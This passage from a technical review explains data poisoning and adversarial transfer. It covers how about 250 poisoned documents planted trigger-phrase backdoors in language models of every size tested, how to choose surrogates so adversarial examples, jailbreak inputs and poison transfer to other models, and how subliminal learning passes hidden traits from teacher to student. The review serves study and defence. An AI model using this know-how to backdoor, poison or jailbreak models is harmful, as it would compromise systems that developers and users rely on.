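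### Does share or number matter for large models?

Training on more data dilutes each poison point with more honest examples. If an attack's success depended only on the poisoned share of the training data, attacks on large language models would need enormous amounts of poison. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

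The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The experimenters measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse writing. Perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested when there were 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

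The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Earlier experiments had given the attacker 0.1% of the data, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. The experimenters tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the minimum is between 100 and 250 and may vary with model size within that range.

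A different backdoor gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained many, perhaps because it has to take enough separate training steps on them. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

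The experimenters chose these simple behaviours partly because they are easy to measure during pretraining. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that makes a chatbot helpful and safe, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more poison. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Leading models train on trillions of tokens, far more than the experiment covered.

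### How overall quality declines

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poison harms a language model's predictions of ordinary text. They trained models in pairs, one on clean data and one with a share ρ of corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase was roughly

C × ρᵃ,

where the exponent a was not a whole number and changed with the model's size and the length of training.

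Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. If a learner estimates an average from honest data with mean 0 and a share ρ of poison with value 1, its estimate is ρ and its squared error is ρ². Halder and colleagues proved that the same exponent holds for any model whose loss is smooth and has a well-defined minimum. A small share of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ρ, but the loss is flat at its minimum, so the harm grows only with ρ², and halving the poison would cut the harm to a quarter.

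To explain other exponents, they built an exactly solvable model, a form of linear regression in which rare, very large examples carry much of the information. The probability that an honest example is larger than u falls as u^(−q), so a smaller q makes extreme examples more common. The learner caps each example's influence at τ. Lowering τ reduces the influence of poison but also discards useful information from large honest examples. The result depends on the amount of data per parameter.

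If each parameter has only a few honest examples, most parameters escape the poison, but a single poison point can overwhelm the honest data for the parameter it hits. A share of the parameters proportional to ρ then has a squared error proportional to τ². Ignoring constants, the total harm is

τ^(−q) + ρτ²,

where the first term is the cost of limiting honest examples. The best limit is τ = ρ^(−1/(q+2)), and the harm is then proportional to ρ^(q/(q+2)).

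If data are plentiful, every parameter receives both honest and poisoned examples, and the honest ones dilute the poison. The harm becomes

(τ^(−(q−1)) + ρτ)².

The best limit is now τ = ρ^(−1/q), which gives harm proportional to ρ^(2−2/q). The table shows how far the harm falls when the share of poison falls by a factor of 100:

| Setting | Exponent for q = 2 | Harm divided by | Exponent for q = 4 | Harm divided by |
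|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few examples per parameter | 0.5 | 10 | 0.67 | 22 |
| Plentiful data | 1 | 100 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Smooth model | 2 | 10,000 | 2 | 10,000 |

Removing most of the poison therefore helps much less when data are scarce, unless q is below about 1.24, in which case it helps more. Simulations matched both exponents. The calculation assumes that the learner sets τ to suit the actual share of poison, which would be unknown in practice.

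The link to language models is more speculative. Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training acts like the limit τ. Training learns some directions in parameter space quickly and others very slowly. As it continues, the model picks up more of the remaining honest signal, but poison also builds up in the slow directions. If the remaining signal shrinks as T^(−β) with training time T, and the influence of the poison grows as T^γ, then for some constants A and B the harm is roughly

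AρT^(γ−β) + Bρ²T^(2γ).

The two terms are of similar size when T is around ρ^(−1/(β+γ)), and the harm is then proportional to ρ^(2β/(β+γ)). This exponent lies between 1 and 2 if honest signal arrives faster than poison accumulates (β > γ).

This account fits the larger models in the experiments, whose exponents start near 1 and rise during training. In smaller models, the exponent falls from 1 towards 0, which Halder and colleagues attribute to a greater mismatch between the training objective and the test. The argument also assumes that the real training runs lasted until about the time when the two terms balance, but Halder and colleagues did not measure this.

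### What clean data never contradict

Halder and colleagues found that harm to ordinary predictions depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned, while Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered for backdoors. Both can be true because clean data correct the parameters behind ordinary predictions but may hardly change the parameters that respond to a rare trigger.

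Suppose that a model predicts wx + vz, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to v is the prediction error times z. Clean examples have z = 0, so they never change v. If each poison point has x = 0, z = 1 and label b, then after K of them, starting from v = 0,

v = b (1 − (1 − η)^K).

With η = 0.01, 100 poison points move v 63% of the way to b and 250 move it 92% of the way, whether the model also trains on a thousand clean examples or a billion. But poison can change w only if it outweighs the clean examples that keep pulling w back.

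A penalty on large parameters makes the share matter again. If the victim minimises the average loss plus ½λv², the fit settles at

v = bρ/(ρ + λ).

With λ = 0.000001, 250 poison points in a million examples bring v to 99.6% of b, but 250 in a billion bring it to only 20%. Real networks also use the same parameters for many purposes, so training on clean text can weaken a backdoor even if the trigger never appears in that text. The number of poison points needed therefore stays constant as the dataset grows only to the extent that clean training doesn't weaken the backdoor.

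The worst-case limits are consistent with this. Kearns and Li count errors only on inputs that occur in honest data, so errors on a trigger that never occurs there don't count. For a targeted attack, the limit is of order dρ, where d is the VC dimension and ρ is the fraction of data that is poisoned, and it gives no protection once d exceeds 1/ρ. Souly and colleagues poisoned 0.00016% of their largest model's training data. At that fraction, the threshold is a VC dimension of about 600,000, which networks with billions of parameters can far exceed.

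By contrast, an attacker who wanted a model to misstate a well-known fact would have to compete with many clean documents that state it correctly, so the amount of poison needed should grow with the number of those documents. Souly and colleagues did not test such an attack. False claims about obscure subjects, such as Hillel and colleagues' false financial news, fall in between.

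## Why do adversarial examples made for one model fool another?

Researchers have studied transfer mainly with adversarial examples, which are simpler than poison because the victim has already finished training.

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) credits Christian Szegedy and colleagues with discovering in 2013 that inputs designed to fool one neural network were likely to fool others. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow showed that transfer is not limited to neural networks. They compared five kinds of classifier on MNIST digits: neural networks, logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input using the most similar training examples.

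Among five models of each kind, trained on separate sets of 10,000 digits, at least 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regressions and at least 49% between neural networks. Transfer between different kinds of model varied more. Examples made on logistic regression fooled a support vector machine 91% of the time and a decision tree 87% of the time. Neural networks were the hardest to fool, with rates between 1% and 38% depending on which kind of model the examples were made on. However, the attacks differed in strength. Changes computed on a decision tree were less than a tenth as large as the others, while those computed on logistic regression and neural networks altered pixels by up to a quarter of their full range, which a person could easily see.

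Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a surrogate logistic regression on the answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96% of the resulting adversarial examples, and Google's misclassified 89%. A surrogate trained on the victim's answers usually matches the victim better than one trained only on the attacker's own data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reported that adversarial examples made for neural networks also transfer to older image classifiers that rely on hand-designed features.

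### Gradients that point the same way

Demontis and colleagues calculated how much an attacker loses by using a surrogate. Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the input, and let s be the surrogate's gradient for the same input. If the attacker changes the input by a small vector d, the victim's loss rises by about g · d. Suppose the length of d can be at most ε. A white-box attacker gains most by moving along g, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖. An attacker who has only the surrogate moves along s, and the victim's loss rises by

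ε (g · s)/‖s‖ = ε‖g‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A cosine is never above 1, so the attack can't gain more by transfer than a white-box attack would. The ratio of the two gains is cos θ, which is called the gradient alignment.

For example, take g = (3, 4), s = (1, 0) and ε = 0.5:

white-box gain = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5
gain by transfer = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5
ratio = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6

The surrogate ignores the second input completely, and the attack still achieves 60% of the white-box gain.

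Attacks can still transfer when alignment is much lower than this. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and the cosine between two random directions in 784 dimensions typically has an absolute value of about 0.04. An alignment of 0.2 is well above that, and an attacker can compensate for the weaker alignment by making changes five times as large, if nobody notices them.

The analysis led Demontis and colleagues to three measures, which they also applied to poisoning:

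- *Gradient size* is the length of the victim's gradient, ‖g‖. It limits the damage from any surrogate.
- *Gradient alignment* is the cosine between the two gradients.
- *Variability of the loss* is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attack point when the attacker retrains the surrogate on new samples of similar data. If it is high, the attacker may have found a weakness that exists only in that particular surrogate.

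Gradient size and variability are comparable only between models that use the same learning algorithm. Alignment can rank surrogates of different kinds.

Demontis and colleagues tested the measures on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained the victim and surrogate models on non-overlapping sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the victim. For each of six learning algorithms, they trained a simple version, with strong regularisation or shallow trees, and a complex one.

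Among the models that could be attacked directly, simple ones had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack than complex ones. Simple models were also better surrogates on average. Their loss varied less from one training sample to another, and adversarial examples computed on them fooled more victims, even when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. The better the surrogate's and victim's gradients aligned, the closer the victim's error under transfer came to its error under a white-box attack.

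A second test used classifiers that labeled Android apps as malicious or legitimate from 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but couldn't remove any, so that the app would keep working. The main results were the same, but random forests (groups of decision trees that vote) resisted the attack much better than they had with digits. The attack on digits changes almost every pixel slightly, and trees can depend on tiny thresholds. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The attack on apps changes only a few features, so it rarely affects enough trees to change the vote.

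The bound assumes the loss is nearly linear close to the input. If the loss is jagged, a white-box attacker who follows the victim's gradient can get stuck, and an attack computed on a smoother surrogate sometimes does more damage. In large networks trained on ImageNet, the gradients of different models are close to orthogonal, so the bound predicts little gain from a single step. It doesn't cover attacks that take many steps or use several surrogates at once, or explain why separately trained models would have similar gradients.

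### Nearly linear models with nearby boundaries

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes both adversarial examples and their transfer to the "linear nature" of neural networks. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so many tiny changes can combine into a large one. Suppose a model has 784 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. If an attacker raises every input with a positive weight by 0.1 and lowers every other input by 0.1, the output rises by 784 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 7.84. Random changes of the same size would typically shift it by only 0.28.

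Suppose the victim's weights all match the surrogate's in size, but only 60% match in sign. The attack still shifts the victim's output by 7.84 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.57, more than five times the effect of random changes. Transfer therefore needs only modest similarity between the models, and models that learn the same task often have at least that much. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows two logistic regressions, trained on different images to separate 3s from 7s, that ended with similar weights.

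If this account is right, an input should have many adversarial directions, and different models should share some of them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted adversarial directions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*. Suppose fooling a model takes a fraction α of the largest increase in loss the attacker could achieve. A direction then fools the model if its cosine with the gradient is at least α. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of these directions can fool the model. For α = 0.15, the limit is 44.

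On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular directions that fooled a small fully connected network, and 25 of them also fooled a deeper one. Random combinations of the directions fooled the deeper network 89% of the time. Convolutional networks shared far fewer directions. Of 15 that fooled the surrogate, only about two also fooled the victim, although random combinations still fooled it 63% of the time. *PubDef* (2023) later collected 264 adversarial examples for the same CIFAR-10 image and found some evidence that those made on robustly trained models lie in a space of few dimensions.

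Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an input has to move before a model changes its answer. For most pairs of models, the boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. In the direction of an attack, an ordinary network's boundary was 1.64 away on average. The gap between that boundary and another ordinary network's was 0.32, or 0.63 if the other network was trained to resist adversarial examples. An attack of length 5 easily crosses all of these boundaries. A change just large enough to fool the surrogate may stop short of the victim's boundary, which could be why examples from one method designed to find very small changes transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for a simple step along the gradient.

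An attack of this kind may not need a surrogate at all. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, and moved each test image a distance of 4 towards the other class:

| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Deep network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

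The digits were still easy to read, although some had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. The attack used only the data, so here the data must cause much of the models' shared weakness. For this task, Tramèr and colleagues proved that accurate linear and quadratic classifiers must share such adversarial examples.

They also built a task in which transfer fails by giving two central pixels in every image artificial values, with opposite signs in the 3s and matching signs in the 7s. A quadratic model can identify the digit from the product of the two pixels, but a linear model can't use them, because neither pixel indicates the class on its own. Before this change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the linear and quadratic models. Afterwards, flipping the sign of the two central pixels fooled only the quadratic model, while the usual attack fooled only the linear one.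 Two accurate models that rely on different information can therefore both be easy to fool without sharing adversarial examples.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the shared information consists of real but fragile patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, and robust if it still agrees after the worst change the attacker can make.

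Suppose a faint texture has the value 0.1 in every cat photograph and −0.1 in every dog photograph, while the shape of the ears has the values 1 and −1. Either feature identifies the class perfectly. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.2, a cat's ear value falls only to 0.8, but its texture value becomes −0.1, the value for a dog. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both features. Two networks that learn the same fragile texture will then make the same mistake when an attacker reverses it.

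To test this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looked wrong to a person, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". For each image, they chose a new class, altered the image slightly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and used that class as the label. They chose the new classes at random in one version of the set and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labelling every dog "cat". They then trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels.

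| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned the visible features would associate the shape of a dog with the label "cat" and misclassify ordinary dogs. The networks must have learned something from the tiny alterations that also helps to classify unaltered images. Linearity alone doesn't predict this result, because it explains how small changes add up but not why they should carry information about the class.

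In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues started with a network made robust by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They built a dataset that contained mainly the features this network used. Ordinary training on that dataset produced a network with good accuracy and some resistance to attack, so changing the data was enough to change how vulnerable the network was.

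The link to transfer is less direct. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50 to make the fixed-rule images, then trained five network designs on them. The designs that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. We would expect this if some designs pick up the same fragile features more readily than others. But five designs are few, and those most like a ResNet-50 might learn more from its images and be fooled more often by its adversarial examples for some other reason.

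Two responses published in 2019 narrowed the claim. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the alterations also contain faint traces of robust features. In the random version, these traces could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy. They are less likely to explain the accuracy in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of one classifier and no property of the data. They don't transfer, and a network trained on them doesn't learn to classify ordinary images. Fragile features therefore can't explain every adversarial example, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. But the result supports their account of transfer, because the examples without useful features failed to transfer.

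The datasets came from networks trained to predict labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questioned whether patterns that help such networks are of much use to models trained in other ways. If they are not, fragile features would explain transfer between similar kinds of models better than transfer in general.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

Some recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A network's layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. For example, ResNet-18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. It can do this by giving each feature its own direction, but the directions can't all be perpendicular. Researchers call this arrangement superposition. Its cost is interference, because activating one feature also slightly activates others. If feature i has direction vᵢ and strength aᵢ, the network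 reads feature j as

aⱼ + the sum, over every other feature i, of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with the direction for "car" by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the network's reading for "car". Such an attack would look like meaningless noise because most of the features it changes have nothing to do with cars.

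Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task. Each input number counts as evidence for one class, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence, so the experimenters could recompute the right answer after any change. The network had to pass this information through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, which made the classes' representations overlap. Gradient-based attacks closely matched the changes predicted from these overlaps, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. In this task, compression was enough to cause the vulnerability, without fragile patterns in the data.

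The data still determined whether attacks transferred. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting values, with seven classes in two dimensions. When evidence for each class occurred independently, the networks arranged the class directions in different ways, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a circular order tended to occur together, the networks all had nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. This suggests a link with the account based on data, in which networks trained on similar data store it in similar ways and so have similar weak points.

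The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues measured how closely the overlaps between class directions in vision transformers correlated with the changes an attack caused in the scores of classes other than the original and the intended one. For instance, an attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when they squeezed the ten classes into two dimensions, but that network classified only 59% of clean images correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Interference therefore explains little about the attacks on the more accurate network. Strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) can restore the correlation because it leads the network to use fewer dimensions. As the number of dimensions in use fell from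 29 to 6, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found the same connection in small networks that stored 100 features in 20 dimensions. More superposition generally made these networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced it. For ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, they could test only how robust training affects superposition, because nobody knows how to control superposition in a realistic network. The robustly trained networks' activations were easier to separate into features, which suggests less superposition but doesn't measure it directly. Gorton and Lewis suggest that superposition could also explain the mislabelled-image experiment, since adversarial changes would contain mixtures of useful features, so that experiment doesn't distinguish their account from that of Ilyas and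 colleagues.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on representations

Two networks can store the same features in different directions and still share adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues proved that rotating all the directions together does not affect which change to the input works best, because only the angles between the directions matter. The rotation does matter if the attacker changes the network's internal values instead of its input.

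*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to explain failed transfer. Suppose one network computes its output from the first of two internal numbers. A second network gives the same output for every input, but its internal space is rotated by 90 degrees, so it uses the second number instead. Any change to the input affects both outputs equally. But adding 1 to the first internal number raises the first network's output by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. With 512 internal numbers and a random rotation, the effect on the second network is typically about 4% as large as on the first, and is equally likely to raise or lower the output.

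Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Changes to the images worked almost as well on the other networks as on the one they were designed to fool. Changes to internal layers fooled the original network just as effectively but mostly failed on the others. Changes to the first layer transferred occasionally, perhaps because the networks have not diverged much by that layer.

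Gupta and colleagues found a similar contrast in language models. Earlier work had shown that strings of text designed to make one model answer harmful requests can work on others. Gupta and colleagues replaced the text with 80 lists of numbers that they fed straight into the model. These attacks rarely transferred between models from different developers, but transferred well among differently fine-tuned versions of one Llama model. The average cosine between the internal representations of those versions was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Gradient alignment with respect to the input would not have revealed this distinction, because it does not account for changes made inside a model.

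The theory was meant to explain a finding by two research groups about models that accept both text and images. Images designed to make one such model answer harmful requests did not work on others. Gupta and colleagues computed text attacks on two models at a time and tried them on 14 others, where success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. They argue that these models treat text as ordinary input, whereas an adapter must first convert images into internal numbers for the language model, and each model's adapter does this differently. When they attacked the adapter's output instead of the image, the attacks did transfer.

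However, calling an image a change to the representation stretches the definition, because the attacker still changes the model's input. Adversarial images can also transfer when the attacker has a different goal. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public CLIP models, which learn to match pictures with captions, to alter images so that they fooled closed commercial models. The altered images still worked after common kinds of degradation, and a screenshot of one misled reverse image search. When shown the original and altered images side by side, the commercial models did not recognise them as the same picture, although they could identify which one had been manipulated.

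These attacks changed what an image appeared to show, while the failed ones tried to use an image to make the models break their rules. The first kind may transfer because different image models represent objects in similar ways, whereas the second may depend more on how a particular model combines images with text. If so, the two sets of results are compatible, but nobody has yet tested this explanation by pursuing both goals on the same pairs of models.

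### Choosing a surrogate for deep networks

Demontis and colleagues recommended simple surrogates for making adversarial examples, based on experiments with small models, including neural networks with two hidden layers. By "simple" they meant strongly regularised, rather than having few parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that larger versions of the same network tended to be more robust than smaller ones, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to how jagged a network's loss is.

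For deep networks, the better-supported advice is to use an adversarially trained surrogate. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that examples made on robust classifiers transferred better than those made on standard ones, whether the goal was any error or a chosen one. The paper's explanation is that fragile features respond to small patterns that are usually part of larger, visible ones. To fool a robust classifier, an attacker has to change the larger pattern, which probably also changes the small patterns that other networks rely on. The result also fits Demontis and colleagues' reasoning, because adversarial training makes a network respond more smoothly to small changes.

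When an attacker tries to imitate another image's internal representation, networks with only a little adversarial training produce the most transferable examples, so more robustness is not always better. Transfer also depends on the type of attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* found that adversarial examples are less likely to transfer if they are of a kind that is harder to resist through adversarial training. An attack that exploits fine details of one network can work very well on that network but fail on others.

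The best surrogate for a given victim may differ from one attack to another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two attacks on systems that detect faked images. Whether the surrogate and victim had the same backbone, the main body of the network, mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for the other. The study did not measure gradients or internal representations, so it can't show which mechanism was responsible. Still, its results suggest that testing with a single surrogate can make a detector look more robust than it is, because few attacks may transfer from a poorly matched surrogate.

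## When does poison made for one model work on another?

Poison is harder to transfer than an adversarial example because it affects the victim model only through its training, and an attacker with only a surrogate model has to guess how that training will go.

### What a surrogate has to get right

The bound on transfer that Demontis and colleagues derived for adversarial examples carries over to poison with one substitution: the victim's validation loss after training takes the place of its loss on the altered input. If the attacker moves a poison point by a small vector d, the validation loss rises by about g · d, where

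g = −(∇ₓ∇_w F)ᵀ (∇²_w F)⁻¹ ∇_w L.

As before, F is the victim's training loss and L is its loss on clean data. The surrogate's gradient s has the same form as the victim's gradient g. The share of the white-box gain that the attacker achieves is again the gradient alignment between s and g.

However, the surrogate now has to match the target's Hessian as well as its predictions. Two models can make similar predictions but have different Hessians, so the same poison point can move their parameters by different amounts.

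Regularisation alone can cause such a difference. Take the earlier example of nine honest points at (1, 1) and a poison point at x with label −3, and add a penalty of ½λw² to the training loss. The fitted slope is

w = (9 − 3x)/(9 + λ + x²),

which is lowest at x = 3 + √(18 + λ). Without a penalty, the best position for the poison is x = 7.2. With λ = 82, it is x = 13. From x = 10, an attacker should therefore move the point left to harm the first model and right to harm the second, so the gradient alignment is −1. By contrast, someone who wants to raise a prediction at test time would increase x in both cases, because both clean models have a positive slope (1 and 0.1).

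The mistake weakens the attack only slightly in this example, since poison placed at 7.2 still lowers the regularised victim's slope by 88% of the largest possible amount. With hundreds of inputs, though, a surrogate can be wrong in many directions at once.

### Digits and faces

Demontis and colleagues tested poison transfer on handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each model on 500 images, measured harm on another 1,000 while computing the poison, and tested on 1,000 more. They added up to 125 poison points, or 20% of the resulting training data, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The surrogates were logistic regression, ridge classifiers, and support vector machines with straight or curved boundaries, each with weak and strong regularisation. The victims also included random forests and neural networks, for which they had no efficient way to compute poison directly.

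In the white-box tests, poisoning degraded weakly regularised models more than strongly regularised ones of the same type, as adversarial examples had. Strongly regularised surrogates had been best on average for crafting adversarial examples, but the best surrogate for poisoning usually had about the same level of regularisation as the victim. The exceptions were strongly regularised logistic and ridge surrogates, whose poison seemed to transfer better to linear victims in general.

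Demontis and colleagues explain this by the variability of the loss. Smoother surrogates had worked better for attacks at test time because their loss varied less. The poisoning objective varied little for most classifiers, perhaps partly because it averages over 1,000 validation images, so the main difference between surrogates was alignment. For support vector machines, surrogates with more variable losses even did better.

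Poison made for another model sometimes did more damage than poison computed on the victim itself. This is probably because a smoother surrogate can help the search avoid a poor local maximum, as with adversarial examples.

Random forests resisted the transferred poison well. Neural networks did too when the poison came from strongly regularised linear surrogates, which produced visibly distorted images. Demontis and colleagues suggest that flexible models can fit such outliers without changing their predictions for other images. These results don't show how well random forests would resist poison designed for them.

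The choice of surrogate mattered less in a second test, on photographs of faces. The classifiers had to distinguish one person from five others, with 300 images each for training, validation and testing. None of the four types of surrogate showed a statistically significant difference between weak and strong regularisation (p-values from 0.11 to 0.75). Demontis and colleagues attributed this to the small training sets. The advice to match the victim's regularisation therefore rests mainly on the results for digits.

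### Deep networks

Attacks called "black-box" vary in how much the attacker knows. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) separates four factors: how much the attacker knows about the features, the algorithm and the training examples, and which features they can change. An attacker might know the algorithm exactly but have poor data, or the reverse, and a single success rate for black-box attacks doesn't show which gap matters.

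To make feature collision less dependent on a single network, Zhu and colleagues, in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, surrounded the chosen test image in feature space instead of placing each poison image on top of it. They looked for poison images x₁, …, x_k and weights c₁, …, c_k, none negative and adding up to 1, such that

f(t) ≈ c₁f(x₁) + … + c_k f(x_k),

where f(t) is the feature list of the chosen image t. If the last layer is linear, t's score is then the same weighted average of the poison images' scores. Suppose training gives three poison images scores of 2, 0.5 and 1 in favour of "dog". With equal weights, t scores about 1.2 in favour of "dog" too, even if none of the three is close to it.

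Zhu and colleagues required this condition to hold in several surrogate models at once, which makes it more likely to hold in an unfamiliar network. They reported success rates above 50% with 1% of the training data poisoned.

That attack works best when the victim keeps most of its existing layers unchanged. Gradient matching, which needs no fixed features, also transfers to networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues found that poison computed on one network design worked well on some others and poorly on at least one, and that computing it on a mixture of surrogate designs reduced the difference.

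In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) ran earlier attacks through the same tests and found that success was highly sensitive to the experimental setup and might not carry over to realistic conditions. For example, gradient matching is sensitive to random cropping and flipping, and a black-box attacker can't be sure which of these the victim will use.

Poison that affects the whole model can transfer between designs if the attacker controls enough data. He, Tian and colleagues, in *Deferred Poisoning*, slightly altered every training image so that victims would do fairly well on clean images but become much more sensitive to small changes. Their method increases the curvature of the loss around each training image. They computed the changes on VGG16, an image network, and trained other designs on the same altered images. With CIFAR-10 and pixel changes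 of at most 3/255 of the full range, the results were:

| Victim | Accuracy on clean images, before and after poisoning | Accuracy under a one-step adversarial attack, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 89% → 75% | 65% → 14% |
| ResNet-18 | 81% → 76% | 60% → 24% |
| ResNet-50 | 78% → 73% | 58% → 29% |

The poison did the most damage to models with the same architecture as the surrogate, but the damage to other models was still large. It also made models less robust to random noise. VGG16 lost 14 points of accuracy on clean images, which an operator would probably notice. On a larger set of photographs, the poison was harder to notice because it lowered clean accuracy by at most one point.

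### Traits that pass between copies of a model

Language models can be poisoned in another way, because developers increasingly train one model on text that another has written. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't just numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, which corresponds to the victim in other attacks, was a fresh copy of the model the teacher was built from. Its answers often showed a preference for owls too.

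A short calculation shows why a shared starting point helps. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with parameters w₀, and a small change v gives the teacher its preference. On the training prompts, the teacher's outputs change by about Jv, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one gradient step to copy these outputs, using squared loss, it moves by ηJᵀJv. The inner product of this step with v is

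v · (ηJᵀJv) = η‖Jv‖²,

which is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that a small enough update brings the student closer to the biased teacher whenever its inner product with v is positive. A student that starts elsewhere has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to owls, so the guarantee disappears.

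Cloud and colleagues showed the effect with a small digit classifier. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that its training did not use. A student with the same starting parameters learned to copy only the three extra outputs on images of random noise, and could then classify digits it had never seen.

In language models, the signal seems fairly simple. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured the average change that the owl-style instruction made to the teacher's internal activations. Adding this "steering vector" to an uninstructed model was enough to produce data that passed on the preference. Students learned a similar vector, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

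The same vector also has model-specific side effects on number prediction. Blank and colleagues found that steering a model with its own vector made it better at predicting its own number sequences. But steering OLMo, another language model, with its vector for a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers of a Qwen model with the same trait. Attacks on internal representations fail to transfer for a similar reason.

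### How much a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues found little transfer between different models, and many took a shared starting point to be essential. Later experiments found that it greatly strengthens the effect but isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied one property at a time, using small models whose training histories are public. For each setting, they counted the students that gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any unpoisoned control did, and measured how far those students had moved:

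| Teacher and student (Pythia, 160 million parameters, unless stated) | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
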